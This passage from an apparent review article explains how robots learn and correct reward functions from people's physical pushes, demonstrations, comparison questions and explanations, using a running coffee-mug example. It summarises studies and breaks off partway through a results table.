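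Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct a real robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. Each person corrected a version that learned from pushes and a version that only gave way to them. With the learning version, people pushed with less total force and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one. On average, they rated the learning version's understanding of the task 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other, but they did not find it more predictable. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers showed everyone the desired path beforehand, all ten people had technical backgrounds, and the robot considered only speed and the one feature that needed correcting.

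Real pushes are imprecise, and people often change something they did not mean to. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended the method so that the robot learns less from these unintended changes.

### A push around a sleeping cat

Suppose a cat is asleep beside route B, and the user pushes the mug around it. The robot has no feature for cats, so its features show only a trip that takes ten seconds longer with the same spill risk. It changes its time weight from −0.9 to −0.8, wrongly concluding that time matters less to the user.

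The next day the robot takes the same route, and the user has to push again. After eight such pushes, the time weight is −0.1. The robot would then choose a 60-second route with no spill risk over the 30-second route with a 1% risk, a choice the user would count as a loss of 2 points. After ten pushes, the weight is positive, so the robot gains reward by being slow.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of the same problem, in which a person pushes a robot away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings its hand closer to the table, so it learns to stay near the table. Tracking uncertainty about the weights does not prevent this, because the software still assumes that some setting of the weights is correct.

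Their remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as a way of changing the features the robot knows. The software finds the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual one:

β̂ = k / (2 × (size of actual push² − size of smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, for example one for each joint of the arm. β̂ estimates β, which in the noisily rational model measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If a much smaller push would have had the same effect, β̂ is low, and the person was probably trying to change something else.

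In an invented example, an arm with seven joints receives two pushes, each with a squared size of 10. The push away from the laptop is close to the smallest push that would reduce the spill risk that much. If that smallest push has a squared size of 9.5, β̂ is 7 / (2 × 0.5) = 7. For the push around the cat, a push with a squared size of 2 would have made the trip ten seconds longer, so β̂ is 7 / (2 × 8) = 0.44.

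The software then converts β̂ into a probability p that the robot's features can explain the push. It does this by comparing β̂ with the values from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. Finally, it scales the change in the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × p × (corrected features − planned features)

The value of p also depends on the new weights, so the software has to find both numerically. If p is 0.1 for the cat, the time weight only moves from −0.9 to −0.89. If p is 0.9 for the laptop, the weights become −0.91 and −0.56, and the robot still goes around the laptop in both kitchens.

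To test β̂, the 2018 study recorded 12 people pushing a robot arm to change a cup's height above the table, its distance from them or its angle. The researchers calculated β̂ with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. It was close to zero without the feature and significantly higher with it. When the feature was missing, the pushes still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as reliable would have learned something false.

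Another 12 people then corrected a robot while it learned. Scaling the change brought the features of the robot's path significantly closer to those of the desired path when the robot lacked the relevant feature, but made no significant difference when it had the feature. People also noticed less unintended learning with scaling, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at doing or understanding the task. That is to be expected, since a robot that ignores a push meant to steer it around a cat has still not learned to avoid the cat.

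### Was it a missing feature or a clumsy push?

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to full demonstrations too, in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The software calculates how well each of many combinations of weights and β explains the demonstration compared with 1,500 alternative trajectories. It keeps the overall size of the weights fixed so that it can compare values of β.

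In the examples, the robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping a cup low, it assigned a high probability to the right weights and the highest β. After a real person's shakier demonstration of the same task, it still favored the right weights, but with a lower β. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body, so when a perfect demonstration kept the cup away from the body, it spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

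The three cases were easy to tell apart, but a low β can also come from a person who is tired or unused to the robot. A robot can also overlook a missing feature. If the cat is lying near the laptop, a push around the cat reduces the spill risk too, so the robot will interpret the push as protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in this way, and that this will happen more as robots consider a richer set of rewards, since one of them will fit almost any single push.

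One way to notice that corrections do not fit is to collect more of them. Each may fit some reward, but eventually no reward will fit them all. If a user pushes the robot around a cat near a laptop, the robot may infer a preference about the laptop, but that would not explain a later push around the same cat in the hallway. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argue that collecting more corrections takes a lot of effort and does not help a robot that must decide during an errand, after only a few pushes. They prefer better models of how people make mistakes.

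How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the robot does next. Bobu and colleagues list several responses to a low β, including learning less, discarding the correction, and stopping to ask. Learning less is sensible whether the user was clumsy or the robot has no feature for cats. But if the robot asks for a lesson about a new feature every time the user's hand slips, the user will soon stop correcting it.

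### What happened before the push

A single correction may contain more information than these methods use. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also consider when a person steps in. If the user lets the robot carry the mug halfway across the room and stops it just before it reaches the laptop, the user probably thought the last part of the trip was getting worse.

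Researchers had 120 people supervise a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, then turned their 876 corrections into comparisons between moments. One set of comparisons was based on the assumption that the corrected path is better than the rest of the planned path. Another was based on the assumption that each moment before the intervention was worse than the one before it. A third allowed for things to improve up to some peak and then get worse. For each set, the researchers trained a network to assign values that fit the comparisons, and tested whether those values revealed the goal of the task and how soon the person would intervene.

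| Comparisons used for training | Mismatch with the true goal (0 is perfect) | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After the intervention, whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After the intervention, moment by moment | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before the intervention, steadily worse | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before the intervention, better and then worse | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The correction itself was the best evidence of the goal, and the moments before it best predicted when the person would intervene. A method that learned from both did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections were not in its training data.

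Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the values to control a robot, so they have not shown that the robot would need fewer corrections. The timing of corrections also reflects people's mistaken beliefs, so a nervous user could teach the robot to treat something safe as dangerous.

### Teaching a missing feature

Once the robot has good evidence that it lacks a feature, the user can teach it that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a method in which the user guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak, for example from directly above the cat to the far side of the room. This is less tedious than putting a number on closeness to the cat at hundreds of positions, and Bobu and Peng note that people are imprecise at giving such numbers.

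*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls this movement a feature trace. The feature's value only rises or only falls along the trace, so a trace through ten positions ranks 45 pairs. The robot learns the feature from such traces, adds it to its list and then works out its weight from the user's correction. In tests on a real arm and a study with simulated robots, this required less data than learning a whole new reward from demonstrations, and the resulting reward worked better in new situations. The paper also extends the method to robots that learn from demonstrations, with the user first teaching each feature separately and then demonstrating how to combine them.

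A robot may already have the right feature but have learned it badly. Suppose it learned a laptop feature while the laptop was always on the left of the desk, and someone then moves the laptop to the right. The feature may still respond to the left side, so when a person pushes the robot away from the laptop, the push will not fit what the robot has learned. If the robot asks for a new feature each time this happens, it will collect a separate laptop feature for every position. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a growing list of features can lead the robot to learn false connections.

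Their test shifts both the planned and the corrected trajectory back to where the object used to be and recalculates the confidence. In a simulated example with a laptop and a vase, both learned features were zero along both trajectories near the laptop's new position, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 for the planned trajectory and 18.6 for the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. The software therefore linked the nonzero feature to the laptop and moved that feature to the laptop's new position. If no feature had fitted after the shift, the robot would have asked the user to teach a new one.

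The demonstration used one simulated arm, with pushes made by moving a cursor. The method assumes that each push concerns one feature, and its basic form assumes that the robot knows which object has moved. An engineer also has to decide how much confidence is enough.

### Features that matter only sometimes

The user minds a full mug near the laptop but not an empty one. A robot with a single weight on closeness to the laptop will be either careless with full mugs or needlessly slow with empty ones, and corrections on different days will keep moving the weight back and forth.

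*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) suggests that in such cases the user's priorities stay the same and the situation changes how much a feature matters. The paper adds a network that adjusts each feature before the reward function weights it. For an empty mug, the adjusted closeness to the laptop should be about the same everywhere. To train the network, the software shows the user two scenes and asks whether the robot respects a particular feature, such as distance from the laptop, better in one of them or equally well in both. The robot can then learn the weights from ordinary comparisons and reuse the adjusted features for other tasks.

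The simulated tests used a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness and a kitchen utensil of varying sharpness. After 100 questions about one feature, the method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the other methods to learn a reward equally well. With only 5 to 10 comparisons, it was up to 15% more accurate. Its advantage was smaller when all three features depended on the situation. It also did not always learn from random questions that distance is irrelevant when a cup is empty or a stove is off, although such cases are the motivation for the method.

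Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about a utensil, answering 100 questions for each of two features. After only 25 questions, they rated the adjusted features as closer to what they wanted than the original ones. The ratings levelled off after about 50 questions. Six people broadly agreed on how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. A manufacturer could therefore start with a common default, but many households would still want to change it.

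### Applying a lesson to new objects

A user who has taught the robot to keep coffee away from a laptop will expect it to avoid a phone as well. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to carry the lesson over. The model first compares the user's demonstrations with ordinary ones, such as the shortest path, and writes down what the user seems to want, for example to keep liquids away from electronics that water could damage. When the robot meets a new object, the model decides whether it plays the same role as one from training. If a phone plays the laptop's role, the software scores trajectories as though the phone were a laptop:

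reward in the new scene = old reward(new scene with familiar objects substituted)

The reward stays the same, so the robot needs no retraining. In four simulated tasks with a pool of more than 50 objects, the researchers measured how often the reward picked the trajectory a person would prefer. GIFT did better than matching objects by appearance, by name, or with a language model that had not been told the user's purpose. It beat the next best method by 7% for placing a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer. For example, after seeing someone pack a paintbrush among other art supplies, GIFT chose modelling clay, while the simpler methods tended to choose a toothbrush or a broomstick. GIFT again favoured the clay in a smaller test with a real robot arm.

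Amin and colleagues point out that the language model may describe the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT cannot express uncertainty. If the model infers that the user wants coffee kept away from all electronics, the robot may have difficulty with the coffee machine.

### Correcting the robot in words

The user could also tell the robot about the cat. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance from the laptop, then widens it to cover other electronics, and finally removes features that do not matter for the task, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

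The researchers compared FLEX with simpler methods on small grid maps, where 1 is the best possible reward and 0 the worst. Each column shows the kind of edit that the robot's list needed:

| Method | Add a feature | Widen a feature | Remove a feature | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
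| Asks the language model for a whole new list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Repeated corrections made the differences clearer. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, the researchers gave five corrections in a row and changed the objects between them. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Twelve people who typed their own corrections also rated FLEX significantly higher than both single-edit methods at understanding what they meant. They watched the robot only in simulation, because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

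Both FLEX and GIFT ran on GPT-4o, which newer language models have overtaken, so some of their mistakes may already be avoidable. A better model will still have trouble guessing unusual or personal preferences. For example, a user who wants the robot to stay away from one chair because the cat hides under it will have to explain this to the robot.

FLEX also uses words only to decide which features count, not to set their weights, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" changes nothing if the robot already has a feature for that distance. The mug robot already counted spills but gave them too little weight, so it would keep taking coffee past the keyboard until a demonstration or a push changed the weight.

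## What should the robot ask when its teaching left something unclear?

A user guides the robot's arm to the desk ten times as it carries a full mug. The mug stays upright every time, but it passes the laptop at distances from 10 to 60 centimetres. The user may not mind how close it comes, or they may mind but have needed all their attention to keep the mug level. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce underspecified features, which the user cares about but whose importance the demonstrations do not show.

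### Why more demonstrations do not settle it

Where the noisily rational model has a single β, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own, which measures how much attention the person paid to it:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁F₁ + β₂w₂F₂ + …)

Suppose two routes are identical except that one spends three seconds near the laptop. A user whose weight on closeness to the laptop is 0 picks each route half the time, and so does a user whose weight is −5 but whose attention to the laptop is 0. A hundred more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help the robot tell these users apart, because both are equally likely to produce them.

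Partial attention causes the same problem, because a weight of −5 with an attention of 0.02 gives the same behaviour as a weight of −0.1 with an attention of 1. The robot only needs the ratios between the weights, which it can learn if all the features share a single β but not if each feature has its own.

### Finding the feature and asking about it

The method that Merker and colleagues propose, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, has five steps:

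1. A language model reads a description of the task and removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary, such as distance from a fork.
2. The software measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations, and works out which set of features the user most probably neglected.
3. The robot names those features, for example by telling the user that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop.
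4. The user gives a few more demonstrations with those features in mind.
5. The software infers the weights again from all the demonstrations. For the first set, it assumes low attention to the named features and high attention to the rest. For the new set, it assumes the reverse.

The second step needs a standard of comparison because the features are measured in different units. If three demonstrations pass the laptop at 10, 35 and 60 centimetres, the variance is 625 square centimetres. If the mug tilts by 1, 2 and 3 degrees, the variance is 1 square degree. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to each possible combination of features and recorded the usual variances. Suppose a variance of 625 is eight times as likely from someone who ignores the laptop as from someone who attends to it. If both kinds of demonstrator were equally likely beforehand, the probability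 that this user ignored the laptop is 8/9, or about 89%.

A large variance in the mug's distance from the laptop could still mean either that the user doesn't care about the distance or that they weren't paying attention to it, and the robot needs the new demonstrations to tell which. If the mug now stays well clear of the laptop, the user cares. If the distance still varies widely even though the user was thinking about the laptop, they probably don't.

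The variance test can miss a feature that the room kept constant. If a wall forces every demonstration to pass 15 centimetres from the laptop, the variance is low and the software will probably treat that distance as the user's deliberate choice. Merker and colleagues list such features among the causes of underspecification, but their test looks for features that vary too much. The first step may also discard an unusual concern, such as one about the chair that the cat hides under.

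In simulations with a coffee cup, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, and could then request up to five more. It generally recovered the reward faster when it asked about the features picked by the variance test than when it asked about random ones. The exception was height above the table, where the robot already behaved well because demonstrations that got the other three features right tended to get the height right too.

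### Twelve people teach a real arm

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm carrying a mug. Before asking for three demonstrations, the robot gave no guidance, showed the route it would currently take, or named the neglected feature. (An experimenter read the robot's words aloud.) The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a reward, and measured how good its favourite trajectories were under the true reward. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, the average changes were:

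| What the robot did first | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current route | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |

Only the explanation helped, but the fifth step of the method accounts for much of the difference. The researchers changed the assumed attention only for people who had heard an explanation, since nobody else had a reason to focus on that feature. Without this change, the result with explanations was −0.017, about the same as the others. When they applied the change to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore help mainly by changing how the software interprets the demonstrations.

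People given the explanation mostly reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot's route often misjudged what the robot had got wrong. But people understood "uncertain about the laptop" in two ways. Some kept the mug as far from the laptop as they could, while others brought it closer than before to show a safe working distance. The explanations did not significantly reduce the workload, and only five of the 12 people preferred them. Another five preferred to see the robot's route, partly because it gave them something concrete to fix.

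The study did not test the hardest part of the problem. The researchers told every participant that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature.

### Choosing between two trajectories

If the robot asks for more demonstrations, the user has to do more of what they have already struggled with. In a sequel, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show two trajectories and ask which one the user prefers.

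Robots asked such questions before. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the standard approach, in which the robot forms a belief about the weights from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. But if the demonstrations happened to pass close to the laptop, that belief is wrong from the start, and the robot uses up its first questions correcting it. Merker and colleagues correct the belief before the first question, using the diagnosis from their earlier method:

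- For features that the user taught well, the robot keeps what it inferred.
- For neglected features, it discards what it inferred and treats all weights as equally likely.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes weights close to zero. The language model judges each feature ten times, and the assumption is stronger the more often it calls the feature irrelevant.

The robot then picks the question with the highest information gain, a rule from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*:

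information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − user's average uncertainty when answering

The second term keeps the questions easy to answer. An earlier rule could lead a robot to ask whether it should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can answer reliably. That rule even treated a choice between two identical trajectories as an ideal question. The new rule gives such a choice no value, because the user would be as unsure of the answer as the robot.

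In the second kitchen, where the detour takes 40 seconds, suppose the user's spill penalty is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. Under the noisily rational model with β = 1, the user prefers the direct route with probability 0.77 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 0.99 bits, the user's average uncertainty is 0.65, and the question gains 0.34 bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.)

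With the corrected belief, the robot is unsure only about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are those in which the two trajectories differ on them. In two simulated scenes, one with coffee and one with a sharp utensil near a stove, this approach earned 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the neglected features were the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the software mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good evidence and has to recover it through questions.

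The researchers also ran the learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a stand-in for a cat. After ten simulated answers, the corrected method kept the knife away from both. With the standard method, the arm passed much closer to the cat if the demonstrations had neglected it.

Another 12 people answered ten questions per task about simulated coffee deliveries. The corrected belief and an explanation naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and combining them worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. The researchers supplied the correct diagnosis and simulated the initial demonstrations, so neither study tested the whole process from a person's careless teaching to a repaired reward.

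Choosing was much less tiring than demonstrating. People who chose rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while those who guided the arm after an explanation in the first study rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but that difference was not significant with two separate groups of 12.

### When naming one feature hurts the balance

An explanation can also teach the robot too much about one feature. In the simulations with one neglected feature, explained questions raised the reward quickly, but the reward then declined as the questions continued.

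Suppose the robot tells the user to think only about spills. Users with spill penalties of 0.3 and 3 will both tend to choose the safer route, however long it takes. Their answers show that spills are bad but not how many seconds of waiting a spill is worth. The software also limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on spills grows, the others shrink. The mug robot could end up asking the user to move the laptop on every trip.

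This decline occurred with simulated users who ignored every other feature. Real people may not follow the instruction so strictly, and in the study, explanations still helped after ten questions. But one participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's attention to include the other features again once the robot has learned the neglected one, but they have not tested when to do so.

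### Teaching people how to answer

Even when a question is clear, the software can misinterpret the user's answer. Suppose the robot shows two ten-second clips that begin at the same point and asks which the user prefers. In one it stands still, and in the other it sets off around the laptop. A user who adds up the rewards within each clip will prefer standing still, because both clips take the same time and standing still risks no spill. A user who judges the robot's decisions will prefer setting off, because standing still wastes time. If the software assumes the wrong way of answering, it will learn the wrong reward.

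Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer instead of changing the software. They taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game, so everyone had the same known reward, and asked them to compare short routes. Training people to compare routes by adding up the rewards, or by judging the decisions, made their answers fit the corresponding preference model significantly better.

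Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted answers significantly towards adding up rewards. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly shift answers in the main version of the game, perhaps because people already tended to answer that way.

Training may be hard to use in a home. When people trained on one game and answered questions about another, the habit of adding up rewards carried over, but training in judging decisions had no significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculations had tired the second group out. Better-fitting answers also did not always help. In the original game, answers from people trained to add up rewards led to worse learned rewards than answers from untrained people. Each group in these experiments had only ten people. A household would also be answering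 about its own wishes, with no scoring rules to consult.

### When is an answer worth the interruption?

Answering a question takes the user time and effort, so the robot should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its behaviour enough to justify that. Suppose again that the spill penalty is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. Without asking, the robot does best on average by planning with a penalty of 0.6, which means taking the detour in both kitchens. The answer would change nothing if the true penalty is 1, because the detour is then right, but it would show that the direct route is better if the penalty is 0.2.

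| | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from the detour if the penalty is 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Loss from the detour if the penalty is 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average value of knowing, per trip | 0.1 | 0.6 |

An interruption has a penalty of 2, so asking the question in the first kitchen is worthwhile only if the robot will make more than 20 trips. In the second kitchen, it is worthwhile if the robot will make at least four.

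This assumes the user's answer is always right. If it is right only nine times in ten, an answer of 0.2 lowers the robot's estimate of the penalty to 0.28. In the first kitchen that is still above the switching point of 0.25, so the robot takes the detour whatever the user says, and asking gains nothing. In the second kitchen the switching point is 0.5, and the same answer is worth 0.44 per trip. The information gain is 0.53 bits in both kitchens, so a robot that considers only information gain would rate the question equally in both.

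Bıyık and colleagues have the robot stop asking when a question's burden on the user exceeds its information gain, but an engineer then has to decide how many seconds of the user's time a bit is worth. Because a robot can also gather information it has no use for, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, choose questions that distinguish only between rewards that lead to different behaviour. In the first kitchen, such a robot would not try to distinguish a penalty of 1 from a penalty of 3. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) adds that information gain favours pairs of trajectories the robot currently scores equally, whether or not they are good, so the user may see no improvement even as the robot's estimate gets better.

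*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the calculation to requests in ordinary language. Its software lists several things the user might mean and predicts how the user would answer a question in each case. It asks the question only if the expected reward after hearing the answer, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected reward for acting immediately. In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, the software satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were simulated, and the software considers only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another.

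In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, the same software asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answer afterwards. A household robot could likewise ask less often about where to put a cushion, which the user can easily move, but not about actions that could spill coffee on a keyboard.

### Models that ignore the cost of asking

A robot that has failed at a task faces a similar choice, and Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate when it should ask what went wrong. In their example, the right repair costs 1, trying a wrong one first adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

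acting: 11 − 10p, and asking: 6 − 1.5p.

The robot should ask when p is below about 0.59. At p = 0.4, the loss is 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting. At p = 0.8, the loss is 4.8 for asking and 3 for acting.

None of the six open vision-language models Pathak and Krishna tested followed this rule. Three asked after every failure, even when the penalty for asking rose from 1 to 10, and another asked less than a third of the time even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right, so Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

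The answer's wording also mattered. When the simulated person described what had happened instead of using the robot's own terms for the causes, two of the four models tested did much worse, falling from 79% to 54% correct and from 77% to 48%. A household robot may therefore learn less from an answer than the calculation assumes.

### Choosing the moment

In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people found a robot's questions helpful and only slightly distracting, but did not find the interaction very comfortable. The penalty for an interruption also depends on when it comes. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that sets a high penalty just after each question and lowers it steadily, so that it doesn't ask several in a row.

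People differ on when they want to be asked questions. In the smart-glasses study by Hu and colleagues, one participant enjoyed chatting while tidying, while another preferred to answer afterwards in a comfortable place. A third wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy.

The mug robot can wait to ask, because the detour is its best choice until it has an answer. It could take the detour today and ask in the evening, when an interruption might have a penalty of only 0.5. A reliable answer would then make up for that penalty on the next trip in the second kitchen and within six trips in the first.

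## How can the user see what the robot is optimising?

A robot that is unsure about the user's spill penalty can ask. But the mug robot may be certain that the penalty is 0.2, because an engineer typed the number in or misleading demonstrations pointed strongly to it. In that case, it will carry the coffee past the laptop without asking, and the user will have to find the mistake. That is easier if the robot can show what its reward function includes and how much weight each item has.

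### Ways to explain a reward

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts explanations into two kinds. In the first, the robot describes the reward function's features and their weights. It can list all the features, list only the most important, or combine several into a broader one, such as "damage". In the second, the robot explains its behaviour. It can show its best and worst trajectories or what it does at a few important moments, or break down an action's score by feature.

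A user can also ask about a particular choice. A contrastive explanation answers "why this and not that?", and a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have altered the choice. In the first kitchen, the mug robot could explain itself in any of these ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
| Features and weights | "Every ten seconds counts 1 point against a plan, every percentage point of spill risk 0.2, and every interruption 2." |
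| Chosen examples | "Watch me carry a full mug past your laptop. The plan I rate lowest is asking you to move it." |
| Why this and not that | "Going around would have cut the spill risk by four points, which I count as 0.8, but taken ten seconds longer, which I count as 1." |
| Smallest change | "I would have gone around if that had added less than eight seconds." |

The list is complete, but the user has to do some arithmetic to discover that a spill penalty of 0.2 makes the robot carry coffee over the keyboard. The eight-second figure is easier to judge because it shows that the robot would accept a delay of only eight seconds to reduce the risk by four percentage points. But there is more than one smallest change, since the robot would also have gone around if the risk on the direct route had been above 6% or if the robot's spill penalty had been above 0.25.

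A summary built from examples of the robot's behaviour can miss the problem. A common method of choosing examples, which Sanneman and Shah planned to use, picks the moments when the robot's best and worst actions differ most in expected reward. But it calculates that difference with the robot's own reward function. Where the two routes diverge, they differ by only 0.2 points under the robot's function but by 3 under the user's, so the summary could leave out the moment the user most needs to see.

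If the reward is a network without named features, the software can compare whole trajectories instead. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) gives the example of a car that earns 4 points for driving straight and would have earned 2 for swerving. This suggests that the reward penalises swerving, but it could also be penalising getting close to the other lane. Wehner generated such pairs automatically and trained a model on them as a stand-in for a person. The model learned much about the reward, including how it applied to other kinds of trajectory, but not everything.

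### Which explanations people understand

Sanneman and Shah designed four tests of whether a person understands a robot's reward. The person describes in their own words how the robot decides, picks the relevant features from a list and weights them, chooses between trajectories as the robot would, and demonstrates what the robot would consider the best trajectory. They expected descriptions of features to work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour in complicated ones.

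*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments in which people understood the reward less well and had a higher workload as the number of features grew. Showing them the full list of features and weights worked well regardless of the number of features, but full or nearly full information also raised their workload. Combined features gave the next best understanding and, when the reward had many features, also went with a lower workload and better ratings. Examples of behaviour therefore did not become more effective than descriptions of features as the reward grew more complex, at least when the complexity came from more features.

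*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) brings together later experiments that also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots were involved. These experiments again showed a trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload. Combining features was a promising compromise, but only if the combinations suited the task and the user. The thesis also found that knowing a robot's weights and knowing how it will behave are separate parts of understanding its reward.

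Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had software choose the combinations, by maximising

information about the reward − β × information about the features.

The second term measures how much detail the explanation contains, and a larger β gives a simpler explanation. (This β is unrelated to the one in the noisily rational model.) Suppose the robot loses 5 points for passing close to a laptop or a phone and none for a bowl or a book. The laptop and the bowl are on the left of the desk, and the phone and the book are on the right.

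| Explanation | Detail | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the desk: 2.5 | 0 bits | 6.25 |
| Left side: 2.5, right side: 2.5 | 1 bit | 6.25 |
| Electronics: 5, everything else: 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| All four objects separately | 2 bits | 0 |

Grouping by side adds detail without reducing the error, while grouping the electronics removes the error with half the detail of a full list.

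The researchers tested both good and bad groupings on people. In one experiment, 51 people saw a grid of 25 squares with the rewards grouped into one to eight regions. They ranked features by importance, drew the path that would earn the most, and rated their workload. When the rewards were random, people tended to score lower when the explanation had more error, with rank correlations of −0.83 for the ranking and −0.68 for the path. They also tended to report a higher workload when the explanation was more detailed (correlation 0.53). When neighbouring squares had similar rewards, people again tended to understand more when the error was lower, but the correlation between workload and detail was only 0.23 and not significant.

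A second experiment, with 47 people, attached rewards to colours. Explanations with less error again helped people rank the features, though the correlations were weaker, at −0.47 and −0.40. These explanations did not significantly improve the paths, perhaps because the pictures were more complicated. A household app could use the method to offer a short explanation first and a longer one on request. In both experiments, however, people were learning a reward the researchers had made up, so they did not have to notice where it differed from their own wishes.

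### Correcting a reward through its explanation

An explanation is more useful if the user can correct it. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) describes REVEALE, a method for robots that learn from ranked trajectories. Suppose the user always steers the mug around a cat asleep on its cushion. The robot could infer a penalty for going near the cat, the cushion or both. If it learns to avoid only the cushion, it will behave correctly until the cat lies down somewhere else.

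REVEALE can find this mistake while the cat is still on the cushion:

1. The software works out which reward function is most probable given the ranked trajectories.
2. The user picks a situation from those trajectories. The software shows the reward there and how strongly each feature affects it, for example −5 for the cushion and 0 for the cat.
3. The user approves or rejects this explanation.
4. After a rejection, the software shows an explanation from another plausible reward function, such as −5 for the cat and 0 for the cushion. The user picks the one closer to what they intended.
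5. The software learns the reward again from the trajectories and the user's answers, and repeats the test until the user approves every explanation.

The method needed about 64 choices between two explanations to reach its best accuracy for linear rewards, and about 256 for neural networks. If the explanations were random, each choice would halve the set of possible linear rewards on average, so seven choices would rule out more than 99% of them, but real explanations are not random.

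Mahmud and colleagues tested it in five simulated tasks where features that usually occurred together, or situations missing from the training data, could mislead the robot. The table gives the average reward in new environments. Signed explanations show whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, while unsigned ones show only how much it matters.

| Task | Rankings only | With signed explanations | With unsigned explanations | True reward |
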